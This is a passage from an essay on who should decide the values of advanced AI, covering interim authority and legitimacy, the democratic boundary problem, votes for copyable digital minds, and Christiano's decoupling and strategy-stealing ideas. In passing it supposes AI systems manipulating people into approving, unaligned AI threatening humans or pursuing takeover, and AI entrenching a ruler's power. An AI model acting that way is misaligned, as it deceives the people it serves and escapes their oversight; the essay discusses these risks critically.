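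The asymmetry is strongest in the case Yudkowsky had in mind, where an unbeatable AI guards every domain forever. If the domains came up for review every twenty years, people could also move from individual to collective choice. Somebody would have to conduct the review, so even an individual arrangement needs a small collective part from the start. Yudkowsky's argument supports including that part, but it does not show that humanity should begin by deciding everything together.

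### Keeping humans in control while they decide

Christiano would leave the procedure open. Discussing his research agenda with Wei Dai, he argued that an aligned AI needs to be competent and to keep humans in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but does not need to know what they would value afterward. People could try several methods and reconcile the results. Designers would then need to understand control, which Christiano considers easier than understanding good reflection.

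He illustrated this with a thought experiment in which an AI keeps a group of people safe, acquires resources and gives the group control of them. After a century the group could answer some questions and postpone the rest for another century.

Wei Dai doubted that people with so much power would leave it unused until they knew how to use it safely, and asked how many would vote to go back for a second century. Christiano replied that life inside need not be harsh, since the group's home could grow into a city and later a country. Wei Dai also expected such a group to spend a long time deciding how to deliberate, and to adopt rules that it could later abandon. A designer could hardly predict where that would lead. Christiano's plan doesn't depend on such a prediction, but the AI must recognise when it has begun to influence the people it is supposed to leave in charge.

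Christiano's approach postpones the choice of how to reflect, but not the choice of who gets to reflect with powerful AI to help them. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, describes assistants that only try to help their operators. People without such an assistant would have little control over anything. If nobody fixes a procedure, the existing distribution of money and computing power determines which humans stay in control.

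### Legitimacy after the fact

Founders have often ignored the regress and hoped for approval later. In 1787 the constitution of the United States was the Articles of Confederation, and amending it required the consent of all 13 states. The convention in Philadelphia wrote a new constitution that needed only nine states to ratify it and would apply only to those that did. James Madison defended the change by arguing that requiring unanimity let one stubborn state block the rest. Zurn points out that this argument explains why the founders broke the rule but does not make breaking it legal.

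The new government began work in 1789 with 11 states, and the other two consented later. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates to the convention, was the last to join. It did so under pressure in 1790, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

Zurn thinks the regress comes from treating legitimacy as a threshold that a government either meets or misses. Suppose a legal system is legitimate as long as no more than 5% of its convictions are unjust. One DNA test that clears a prisoner could push it over the limit, and its citizens would no longer have a duty to obey. Zurn would instead treat legitimacy as an ideal that a system approaches over time. The first convention then has only a little legitimacy, but it can create rules under which more people consent, and those people can improve the rules again.

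This is the best reply to the regress, because it explains how a legitimate government could ever have come about. But applied too generously, it would excuse almost any seizure of power by people who promise to improve. Olson objects that nobody can judge a constitution's legitimacy now by guessing how later amendments will develop it. Founders can claim credit only for reforms that have already happened.

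The American case also shows how slow correction can be. Enslaved people could neither vote on the constitution nor leave, yet three-fifths of their number counted towards their states' seats in Congress. The constitution barred any amendment that would end the international slave trade before 1808. Slavery ended only in 1865, after a civil war, when most of the people enslaved at the founding were long dead. Scholars still dispute whether the states ratified the amendments of that period lawfully. Later approval is therefore weak evidence unless the people whom the founders excluded also approve, while they can still benefit.

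### Judging each step of reasoning

Some alignment researchers would check each step of the reasoning instead of looking for a first authority. Courts already do this in a small way: they can refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk, without having a complete theory of good judgement. An AI could likewise give no weight to human approval that it had obtained by deception or threats. An AI that accepted all later approval as genuine would have a reason to manipulate people into approving.

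These researchers call such reasoning "legitimate", but they mean that it deserves trust, not that the reasoner has a right to decide for others. People also disagree about which steps are sound. A religious believer may count revelation as evidence while a secular philosopher considers that a mistake, and the two standards could lead to different futures. The regress then returns as a dispute over which standard to use. The approach works better for ruling out steps that nearly everyone considers corrupt, such as bribery, and leaving people to settle the rest in some other way.

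### What an interim procedure needs

The starting procedure doesn't have to be perfect, but every way out of the regress relies on people being able to correct it. The conditions for correction therefore have to be in place before reflection begins.

The interim authority must avoid lock-in, meaning acts that would take the decision away from later people. It should not settle other star systems, create vast numbers of new voters or train AI systems to defend its own rule. It cannot avoid every lasting effect, because delay sometimes has irreversible effects too, for example when people are dying of a disease that AI could cure.

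There must also be a process for amending the rules, and the interim authority must not control that process. Amendment should take more than an ordinary majority, to prevent the slide that Gafni describes, but less than unanimity, which would let any single member block a change, as Rhode Island did under the Articles of Confederation.

Nobody may be excluded in the meantime, because a promise to include people later is worth little if they have no vote, information or resources with which to enforce it. Deciding who must be included is harder, because a vote on that question would already need a list of voters.

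Most other decisions can wait, including the final weighting of votes, the permanent division of resources, how much to leave to smaller communities, and the moral questions themselves.

Even a well-meant interim rule can become permanent. West Germany's founders called their 1949 constitution a "Basic Law" because they intended it to last only until the country reunited. In 1990 the eastern states joined under the existing law, and Germany kept it. By then the country had held free elections under it for four decades, so few people minded. An interim arrangement for AI might last just as long without gaining the same support.

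A missed deadline for review is an early sign of this, especially if the authority sets the new date itself. Another is growing use of ordinary powers to get around the amendment rule. Gafni warns that control of budgets, appointments and emergencies can make such a rule ineffective. Observers should also ask whether any rival group still has the computing power and skilled people to run a different arrangement, and whether those who were waiting to be included are still excluded.

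AI may give interim rulers less reason to share power. In an extension of Gafni's model, voters care about both making correct decisions and benefiting from existing resources. The ruling group that can last is smaller when its members are better judges and when more of their benefit comes from those resources. Rulers with excellent AI advisers would need other people's judgement less, and automated industry could make control of existing resources more valuable.

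## Who is included in the decision

Even an interim procedure needs a list of voters, but a vote to choose the first list would itself need a list of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name Frederick Whelan gave it in 1983. Whelan concluded that democracy cannot determine its own demos (the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision), because it is a method for a group that already exists. The American political scientist Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that nearly all the great philosophers of democracy had neglected the question, and in 1989 he too wrote that democratic ideas do not yield a definite answer.

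People who sincerely support democracy can disagree about who should be included in a decision. Arrhenius gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 settlement in Northern Ireland, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum on it, while the British government spoke for Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have rejected both options because they rely on a border that nationalists consider arbitrary.

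The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought each society should decide for itself who counts as part of "the people". Robert Dahl replied that Britain would then count as a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote (Song, 2012, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*). By Schumpeter's standard, a company that polled only its shareholders about its AI's values could call the result democratic.

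### Everyone the decision affects

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Arrhenius, who defends it, imagines that the US government plans a nuclear test and holds a national referendum on the site. Fallout would harm only Americans if the test were in Nevada and only Mexicans if it were near the border. Americans choose the border site in a vote that excludes Mexicans. If one country's citizens instructed an AI to put their own interests first, it could produce similar results on a larger scale.

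The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it seems circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. Song reports that Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the electorate must include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible ballot question. That means virtually everyone in the world, for every decision.

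Arrhenius thinks a narrower reading avoids the circularity. A person has a stake in a decision if they would be better off under some of the available options than under others. Suppose policy 1 would give group X 10 units of benefit and take 10 from group Y, while policy 2 would give X 5 and leave Y as it is. Y has 10 units at stake and X has 5, so we can tell that both belong in the demos before we know the result. Where effects are uncertain, he would adjust people's influence according to the probability that their interests are at stake.

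This works when the two options are fixed. But somebody chose those options, and people who would have gained from a third also have a stake in that choice. Goodin's reading includes them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends his reading as the only coherent one, but adds that it cannot distinguish one demos from another.

Goodin's and Arrhenius's readings lead to nearly the same answer for the largest decisions about AI, because everyone alive has a stake in whether AI systems may run armies or settle other star systems. The readings differ on smaller matters. For example, Goodin would include Texans in a decision about how an AI tutor in Icelandic schools discusses religion, but Arrhenius would not.

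Being affected by a decision does not always justify a vote on it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her answer matters greatly to all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius replies that influence comes in several forms, so the woman can have a veto while the suitors may only plead their case. Miller (2020) goes further in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, arguing that affected people can usually demand that their interests be considered, but only sometimes that they be included in the decision. Job candidates, for example, have a great deal at stake in a hiring decision but no claim to sit on the committee.

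Job candidates can rely on a hiring committee to be fair partly because courts and rival employers limit what it can do to them. A dominant AI developer could also promise to consider everyone's interests, but people might have no court to enforce the promise and no rival developer to turn to.

### Votes weighted by stake

Equal votes may be unfair if people with more at stake in a decision should have more influence over it. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose giving people power in proportion to their stakes. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) apply a similar idea to voting. They argue that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects them, regardless of their weight in other decisions.

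Suppose a town of 100 people uses an AI to direct traffic and must decide whether the AI may send all lorries down one street. The 90 people who live elsewhere would each gain 1 unit from quieter roads, and the 10 who live on the street would each lose 12.

| Rule | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 90 | 10 | The lorries use the street |
| Stake-weighted votes | 90 × 1 = 90 | 10 × 12 = 120 | The lorries stay off it |

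Weighting votes by stakes prevents a group from accepting a total loss of 120 for a total gain of 90. Between two options, the one with the larger total benefit always wins if people vote for their own interests and someone has measured the stakes correctly.

That second condition gives the person who measures the stakes a lot of power. An assessor who put each resident's loss at 8 would reverse the result, 90 to 80. Residents also have a reason to exaggerate, and people disagree about which losses count. Arrhenius would give no weight to a person's disgust at what the neighbours do in private, however strong. If financial losses counted in full, data centre owners would have very large stakes in almost every decision about AI.

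Weighting doesn't protect a minority from every heavy loss either. If 130 people lived elsewhere, they would win 130 to 120, even though each person on the street would lose 12 times what each of the others gained. To protect the people on the street in that case, the town would have to give them a right or a veto.

### Everyone the decision binds

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a decision binds. It would include someone whom a law forces to sell their house, but not someone who is merely affected by a decision, such as a buyer who loses a house to a higher bidder. Arash Abizadeh defends a version based on coercion, arguing that a state invades the autonomy of the people it coerces and so owes them a say in how it uses its power. Since border controls coerce foreigners, Abizadeh concludes that foreigners should have a say in them. For Ludvig Beckman, people are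 subjected to a decision only if they have a legal duty to obey it and institutions can enforce that duty.

The all-subjected principle may also include almost everybody. South Africa would punish anyone who went there and broke its laws, so in a sense those laws already bind everyone. Miller replies that subjection counts only if it shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties even in the best version of the principle, and suggest treating subjection to the law as one way of being affected.

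Whether an AI's values bind anyone depends on what the AI controls. If a chatbot refuses to write a poem, its user can try another chatbot, but an AI that a government uses to decide on benefits or arrests binds everyone under that government. If one company's systems ran most banks, courts and armies, the company could bind the whole world without passing a law. Developers therefore have a reason to describe their systems as services that people are free to refuse. A designer can test that description by asking what happens to someone who refuses.

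The principle may also give people a say too late, because an AI system's makers may have fixed its values years before it governs those people.

### A people able to govern itself

The affinity principle gives a say to people who share a nation or a culture. Few theorists of the boundary problem defend it in this simple form, because nationality is a poor indicator of whom a decision harms. Abizadeh also objects, in *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), that nationalist and democratic theories both justify power by reference to the people subject to it.

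Song has a better argument for keeping states at the centre, which is that political equality requires more than the vote. Voters also need enforced rights, time, information, and enough solidarity to listen to each other and support the poor. For now, states are the main bodies that provide these things. If every decision had its own demos, people would spend much of their energy disputing who could vote, and representatives would not know whom they answered to. A world state would have a stable demos, but Song expects each person to have little influence in it and fears that a dominant power would use it to rule the rest.

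The evidence on how a country's size affects democracy is mixed. Voter turnout is highest in very small countries, but one large statistical study found that bigger countries score higher on some measures of democracy. Song distrusts those measures, one of which rates Switzerland as fully democratic in the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections.

National publics would be poor judges of AI systems that act everywhere. Miller offers a way to reduce this problem without enlarging the group that decides. He distinguishes a body's constituency (who decides) from its domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and its scope (which questions it may decide). When these do not match, any of them can be changed. For example, Mexicans could get a vote on American nuclear tests, or the United States could stop testing near the border. Likewise, a national public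 could set the values of AI in its own schools and courts but have no authority over what AI does abroad or in space. Limiting the domain does not work for systems that put everyone at risk wherever they run, such as an AI that could cause human extinction. Either everyone needs a say in such a system or nobody should build it.

### Whether including everybody ends the regress

Whelan's deeper objection to the all-affected principle was that people would first have to vote on who is affected, and before that on who could take part in that vote. This is a version of the general regress of procedures. Arrhenius (2004) replied in a footnote to *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that the regress has an obvious end, "when everybody is included".

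Arrhenius later withdrew this claim, crediting the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with the objection that each step back need not involve more people than the one before. For example, ten people could choose the ten who choose the ten who decide. Arrhenius still suggests that everyone should ideally vote once on what counts as being affected, and that later decisions could use the answer. But "everyone" also needs a definition, since it might mean all living humans or might include future people, animals and artificial minds.

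Arrhenius's main reply to Whelan, which does not depend on the footnote, is that theory and evidence should determine who has a stake, much as no utilitarian would let the principle of utility determine what well-being is. This may show that the question has a correct answer, but someone must still apply that answer to billions of people, and those who lose their votes will question that person's right to do so.

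In the 2024 chapter *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini argues that theorists should stop looking for a general democratic principle of inclusion and instead ask which distribution of power suits a given practice. In Valentini's view, democracy is a family of institutions justified by equality, stability, basic rights and other values in some circumstances but not in others. For example, a teacher sets the exam because that tends to produce fair exams, even though the exam affects the pupils more.

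Valentini tests the rival principles on two votes from 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, Valentini could not vote in either the Brexit referendum or the US presidential election. The US result seemed to have higher stakes, but being excluded from the British vote felt more unfair. Valentini explains that Britain could easily have included long-term EU residents, and that they had moved there on terms that the vote might change. Neither fact is part of any of the three principles.

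One person's sense of unfairness is weak evidence, and Valentini admits that the argument about changed terms may fail, since each EU country still has the right to leave. The approach also works best where people agree what a practice is for, as they mostly do with exams. People do not agree what advanced AI is for, which is why they need a procedure. Still, Valentini raises two questions that a designer might otherwise miss: whether including a group is feasible, and whether a decision changes terms that people already rely on.

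### Why leaving someone out is a value judgement

Designers still face the boundary problem if they build an AI that finds out for itself what society values. Seth Baum (2020), who studies global catastrophic risks, argues that society has no single ethical view for an AI to find. Designers therefore have to choose whose views the AI includes, which Baum calls standing, as well as how it identifies those views (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation). Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, for example, gives standing to all living humans, measures what they would want if they knew more, and acts where those wishes agree.

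The choice of who has standing, meaning whose interests count, can settle a question before anyone gives an opinion. Suppose 60 people want cheap meat and 40 want to spare hens from pain. If only people have standing, cheap meat wins by 60 to 40. If 100 hens also have standing and a proxy votes on behalf of each one, cheap meat loses by 140 to 60. A designer who leaves the hens out assumes that their pain matters only as much as humans care about it. Including them is also a value judgement, and so is giving each hen as much weight as a person.

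The other two choices can still exclude people who have standing. For example, an AI might grant standing to all humans but learn their views from what they post online, which would leave out the views of people without internet access.

### Children, future people and animals

Some of those AI will affect cannot vote. Magaña (2023), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, argues that a principle of inclusion must specify what form inclusion takes. It could be a vote, a representative, or an ombudsman (an official who speaks for a group's interests). The table shows how the three principles apply to the hard cases.

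| Group | All affected | All subjected | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Included, often with larger stakes than adults | Included, since laws bind them | Included as members of the people |
| Future people | Included if present decisions can affect them | Not yet bound, though a lock-in would bind them | Included at most as the people's descendants |
| Animals | Included if their pain counts as a stake | Humans coerce them, but they cannot follow laws | Usually left out |
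| Artificial minds | Included if they have interests | Included if they must obey rules they understand | Depends on whether humans accept them as fellow members |

Children are the simplest case, because most of them will become competent voters. Until then, parents could vote for them, though some would use the extra vote to serve their own interests. A decision that children can reopen as adults wrongs them much less than one they cannot change.

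Whether to include future people is a harder question. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that nobody can affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out doesn't breach the all-affected principle. The non-identity problem makes such a view less strange than it sounds. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, and people who would not otherwise have existed can hardly complain that a policy made them worse off. But an AI with locked-in values would still be acting after these people were born, and could harm them then.

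*Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022) summarises Arrhenius's proposal to give future people "guardian angels" who vote in their interests. Arrhenius found that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, which counts the well-being of any extra people as a gain. This might happen if votes were weighted by stake and possible people had a stake in being born. The angels of a trillion possible people could then outvote every living human on a plan to create them. Giving future people a fixed number of seats would prevent this, but living people would choose the number.

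An ombudsman seems more suitable than a vote for representing animals. Humans can often tell what causes an animal pain, but they can only guess what it would think about an AI's other values.

### Minds that can be copied

Bowman also summarises a paper on artificial minds by Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg. They argue that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle excludes an AI merely for being artificial. To qualify, an AI would need both agency (roughly, the ability to act for reasons) and patiency (what happens to it matters for its own sake). They are uncertain whether any AI will ever have both. A system that argues well about politics but feels nothing might have only agency, and a simulated mouse that feels pain might have only patiency.

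Suppose some AIs do qualify for a vote. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss minds that can multiply by copying, far faster than humans have children. An operator who ran 10 billion qualifying copies in a world of 8.2 billion humans would control 10 billion of the 18.2 billion votes, or about 55%, if the copies voted as the operator had trained them to. The operator could then outvote all humans even if they voted together. If humans split 4.3 billion to 3.9 billion, just over 400 million copies could reverse the result. Weighting votes by stake would not prevent this, since each copy has its own stake, for example in whether someone switches it off.

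One remedy is to give all the copies a single vote between them. Nobody could then win an election by making more copies. But copies that had lived apart for years might disagree, and 10 billion minds would share the influence of one person. Another remedy is to give the copies a fixed share of the total vote, such as 10%. Each human vote would then count about 11 times as much as a copy's, which is hard to defend if the copies matter as much as people do.

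A better approach is to control the creation of minds that qualify for a vote. Creating one would require the consent of existing voters, and new minds would vote only once they no longer depended on their maker. This would prevent the conflict instead of settling it in one side's favour. But it would require a body to police the world's computing power, and that body would need checks of its own.

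Magaña warns against trusting intuitions that favour exclusion, because such intuitions have been badly wrong in the past. The warning applies to people who feel sure that no machine could deserve a vote, and it is a reason to settle the status of artificial minds before anyone creates billions of them.

### Signs of a badly drawn boundary

A common sign that people have been wrongly left out of decisions is that the burdens keep falling on them. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, and the whole city lies within 40 kilometres of it. Arrhenius notes that Danes had hardly any democratic influence over where the plant went, how Sweden maintained it or when it would close. A comparable sign in AI would be a developer testing its riskiest systems in countries whose people had no say over them.

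A sudden change in the number of voters should also raise suspicion, especially if one side caused it. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias an AI by changing the society whose values it follows, even through fertility policy or genocide. Copying minds would be a faster way to do this.

Designers can also count the votes separately for several groups that could defensibly make the decision, such as an AI's users, a country's citizens and a sample of all the world's adults. If the groups agree, the choice among them matters little for that decision. If they disagree, whoever chooses the group determines the result, so a policy that people can reverse is safer.

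## Letting each person decide through their own reflection

Each principal could settle value questions with help from their own AI, then spend their own money, computing power and other influence accordingly. There would be no vote, so nobody would have to draw up a list of voters. One person's AI might fund animal sanctuaries while another's bought paintings, and neither owner would need the other's approval. Christiano's version of this option starts from a worry about competition.

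### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano distinguishes competition (making money, running campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars) from deliberation (working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements). Competition pushes people to become whatever kind of person wins. Someone in a hurry may hand decisions to the first AI available, even if they trust their own judgement more. Christiano fears that AI will speed up competition so much that people end up with values they never chose.

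One remedy is a truce, in which two rivals, Alice and Bob, stop competing until they know what they want. But the truce would have to cover economic growth as well as war, because a factory that Alice builds today gives her an advantage later. Christiano doubts that people can arrange this soon, so he proposes decoupling, in which the competition continues but no longer affects what people conclude. Alice's AI earns money for her, protects her and fights for her if necessary, while she takes years to think. Once she knows what she wants, she tells the AI how to use what it has gathered. If Bob's AI does the same for him, neither gains by rushing.

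Christiano imagines people living recognisable lives during this time, arguing, adjusting their norms and raising children. He had in mind ten years or more, perhaps a generation, though he later conceded that this might be unrealistic. He thinks we would lose little by waiting, and guesses that each year's delay in settling space would reduce the future's value by about a billionth.

The separation is incomplete because Alice and Bob still need to talk. If they deliberated apart, they would learn nothing from each other and might come back as enemies. But if they talk, each could use the conversation, or a persuasive AI, to manipulate the other.

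The contest can also end before they reach an agreement. As Bostrom noted of his common good principle, promising to share is a small sacrifice only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such promises to insurance, which nobody can buy for a house after lightning has struck it. Christiano suggests a minimal early deal, in which the winner later divides resources as the two would have agreed to without knowing who won. But they would have to make even that deal quickly, and decoupling was supposed to spare people from hurrying.

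### The strategy-stealing assumption

Decoupling works only if an AI that keeps its owner's options open can compete well against AIs that don't. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano examines the idea that humans could copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future. A group of humans with similar resources would then gain about as much influence as the AI, and could decide later what to use it for. The name comes from a game theory argument about symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

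Real contests offer no such guarantee, and Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that alignment may be too hard. If every clever AI ends up wanting paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. Humans are also fragile, so an AI that needs no food or air could threaten them with a plague. And if Alice's AI does whatever Alice wants, a rival could prevail just by changing what Alice wants.

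Intent alignment itself may be a handicap. An AI that respects its owner's wishes may have to give up a subtle strategy that the owner does not understand, whereas an unaligned rival does not need anyone's approval.

People who care what happens if they lose may also do worse than people who don't. Suppose Alice values winning at 3, a win for Bob at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. Bob values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. Alice moves first, then Bob. Each can press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. Each can also pass or surrender. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

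If Alice passes, Bob would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and she can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Pressing the button herself is worth 1.8 to her and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders, although she had the same button and the first turn. Strategy-stealing works when one side's gain is always the other's loss, but here both can lose. People's starting values then affect who wins, and decoupling fails to protect those who most want to avoid a disaster.

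### How much value bad deliberation could lose

People who are fully protected from competition could still deliberate badly. Christiano admits that competition now limits foolishness. People who never think about the future, communities that reason their way to insane conclusions, and careless people who keep building dangerous machines all tend to lose influence to others. If deliberation were completely decoupled from competition, they would keep their full share of influence and could use it for projects that nobody really likes.

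In a 2021 exchange, Wei Dai asked Christiano how much of the future's potential value such failures would destroy. Wei Dai estimated more than 50%. Christiano guessed about 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones.

Wei Dai suspects that very few people know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. Modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. People also hold beliefs partly for status, so standards of reasoning can drift as fashions do. Societies that happened to drift towards good standards used to gain influence over the rest, but it is unclear what would correct the drift without competition. Wei Dai also saw standards getting worse at the time of writing. Several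 people close to Wei Dai had become certain that the 2020 US election was stolen, and one of them, whom Wei Dai had trusted with a lot of money, thought the COVID vaccine would endanger Wei Dai's life.

Christiano replied that there is little evidence of permanent decline. Violence or insecure property plays an essential part in many scenarios where societies decline, and decoupling is meant to remove both. He worried more that people will lock in a poor view before they have time to change their minds. Even so, he rated bad deliberation about as important as AI alignment, and guessed that it received 10 to 100 times less investment.

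Neither estimate is based on data, but the difference between them matters for the design. Christiano thought competition might halve the easy failures and do little about the hard ones. By his figures, removing competition would lose about 5% of the future's value, which could be worth accepting to let people choose their values in peace. If Wei Dai is right, the loss could be several times larger. They disagree about whether people who are safe and rich eventually recover from bad ideas, and few societies in history have been in that position.

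As a safeguard, Christiano prefers to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible. For example, a rule might stop people from ordering their AI to enforce their current creed forever and ignore any later change of mind. This precaution is sensible under either estimate, but someone would need the power to enforce it on everyone.

### What a personal reflection procedure must specify

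An AI that helps its owner reflect needs a standard for good reflection. Since Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, philosophers have tried to define a person's good by imagining a better-informed version of that person. In ideal adviser theories, something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue it. The theories use the adviser's advice rather than the adviser's own wants because those wants may differ from yours. For example, you may need to look up when a film starts, but your ideal adviser already knows.

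The philosopher David Sobel raised several objections in 1994. A person changes over time, so there are many possible advisers, and they may disagree. Some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one changes how a person sees the next. The adviser might therefore have to live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, which could distort their judgement or drive them mad. An adviser used to perfection might also conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

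One response is to simulate many versions of the person, each developing differently, and let them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This deals with the disagreement and makes the amnesia unnecessary. But somebody has to choose the members, no member has lived every life, and the objection about being better off dead remains.

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which sets the available options, and a strategy, which determines how the person uses them. Gloor's favourite environment is a comfortable place, such as a house by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser, simulated conversations with historical figures and experiments on copies of oneself. A conservative strategy protects some existing convictions, while an open-minded one delays forming convictions. Gloor thinks neither is best for everyone.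 Even setting up the environment requires choices that may affect the outcome.

| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Company | Loneliness can distort judgement, but companions bring their own values |
| Changes to the mind | The present person might not trust a cleverer successor |
| The adviser's wording | No way of putting an argument is completely neutral |
| Order of arguments | Principles adopted early affect how a person judges later ones |
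| Stopping point | Stopping early protects present convictions, but an open-minded search may never end |

The order in which people read arguments matters because they become more attached to a principle when it fits everything else they believe. Suppose Dana reads that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, and adopts the idea because it fits her other beliefs. She later reads that people owe most to their own families, and rejects this because it conflicts with what she now believes. If she had read the same arguments in the opposite order, she might have adopted the view about families and rejected the one about suffering, even though she would have reasoned just as carefully.

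Her AI could test this by simulating how she would respond to the arguments in many orders. She could be more confident in the result if the simulations agreed. If they disagreed, her values would be what Gloor calls under-defined, meaning that nothing about her picks out one set of values as hers. She would then have to commit to something herself, though Gloor accepts that some people may be content to leave their values under-defined. An AI that picks one order without telling her has partly decided the question for her, even if it is trying to do what she wants.

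Decoupling also changes the conditions of reflection. Gloor points out that people often commit to a cause because others urgently need help, and that this urgency disappears if the outside world is paused. Someone who reflects in perfect safety may reach a calmer conclusion or care less.

### Goods that everyone wants and nobody buys

Some goods would go unfunded even if everybody reflected well. Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, so an extra dollar does a peasant about 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. Each noble cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together, so they give one peasant's welfare a millionth of the weight they give their own. A noble therefore values giving a peasant a dollar 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01, times as much as keeping it.

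The table shows what one noble gains or loses, by their own values, from giving a dollar or keeping it.

| The other 999 nobles | This noble gives $1 | This noble keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| All keep their dollar | −$0.99 | $0 |
| All give their dollar | $10 − $1 = $9 | $9.99 |

Each noble does 99 cents better by keeping the dollar, whatever the others do. So nobody gives, although each noble would be $9 better off if everyone gave. Christiano calls goods like reducing poverty and ending factory farming moral public goods, because many people want them for moral reasons but no one values them enough to pay for them alone. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a million people each own a distant galaxy and value a personal use of it a thousand times as much as a use that everyone appreciates. If they all switch to the shared use, each gets a thousand times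 as much of what they value.

Personal AIs could negotiate a contract to make everyone pay, but Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to write one that works. If the contract needs all 1,000 signatures, one refusal stops it. If it needs only 900, it raises $900, which is worth $9 to each person. But a person's signature makes a difference only when exactly 899 others sign. If more sign, that person would rather benefit without paying. When each person signs with the probability that makes signing and refusing equally attractive, about 89.5%, the contract succeeds only about 33% of the time. Advanced technology might also let people alter their minds so that they stop caring about what the contract funds. The contract's designer would then leave them out, and others would pay for what they used to want.

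Forethought favours spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a few, able to tax people for goods they vote for. It warns against a future in which individuals have total control of their own resources.

This conclusion depends on what people want. Some people give a fixed share of their income to good causes however much good the money does, so a contract or tax that made giving more effective would not make them want to give more. In other cases, spreading wealth without coordination works worst of all. Suppose 1,000 people have $1 million each, and each wants $1 million worth of personal goods and no more. Each also values a dollar spent on a shared good at one cent. Acting separately, they spend everything on themselves. A ruler with the same tastes who owned the whole billion would spend $1 million on personal goods and $999 million on the shared good. If the 1,000 people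 could bind one another to contribute, they would spend the whole billion on it. The example shows that equal wealth is not enough, though it doesn't make rule by one person attractive, because nobody could correct a ruler who wanted something worse.

### Questions that one person cannot settle

Other value questions need one answer for everybody. Someone who concluded that conscious artificial minds would suffer terribly could refuse to create any, but that would achieve little, because even if only one person in a million wanted to create them, that would be about 8,000 people.

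People also cannot decide individually whether the minds get a vote, because a vote affects everyone bound by the election. If each mind instead counted as a principal with its own AI and resources, existing people would have to agree whether to give up some of their own resources. People may even face the question early, during their own reflection, because the parliament of simulated selves and Gloor's experiments both use copies of a person that might be conscious.

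Individuals also need common rules about what counts as an attack and who gets unclaimed resources. If whoever reaches a star first may keep it, everyone has a reason to send ships before they have finished thinking. Christiano expects strong global coordination before people settle space, so even his plan leaves some decisions to a collective. This could also ease Yudkowsky's worry about separate domains.

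### When AI and wealth start out unequal

If every AI competes equally well, decoupling preserves the shares of influence that people start with. Someone with $10 billion would still have a million times the wealth of someone with $10,000 after both had reflected. People without a capable AI might lose even their small share. Letting each person decide has a good claim to legitimacy where a choice affects only the person who makes it, but it cannot correct an unfair starting division of resources. That would require a separate decision about how to divide them.

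Some writers would reduce the inequality by giving everyone a powerful AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that widely available superintelligent advisers could help citizens keep power democratically distributed. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, by the technologist Naam (2026), argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI. Naam wants many developers to compete, with some releasing models that anyone can download and run. Defenders could then use AI to secure their own systems, and people could use one company's AI to check another's.

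In *two ai futures to choose from*, Naam accepts that widespread AI will lead to accidents and misuse, but argues that earlier technologies did more good than harm despite such problems. Naam puts the burden of proof on people who want a single, tightly controlled AI, because a century of evidence supports the danger of concentrated power, while runaway AI is largely hypothetical. A reader replied that diversity is no comfort when the technology is nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* similarly compares spreading AI widely to giving all 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good people shoot better.

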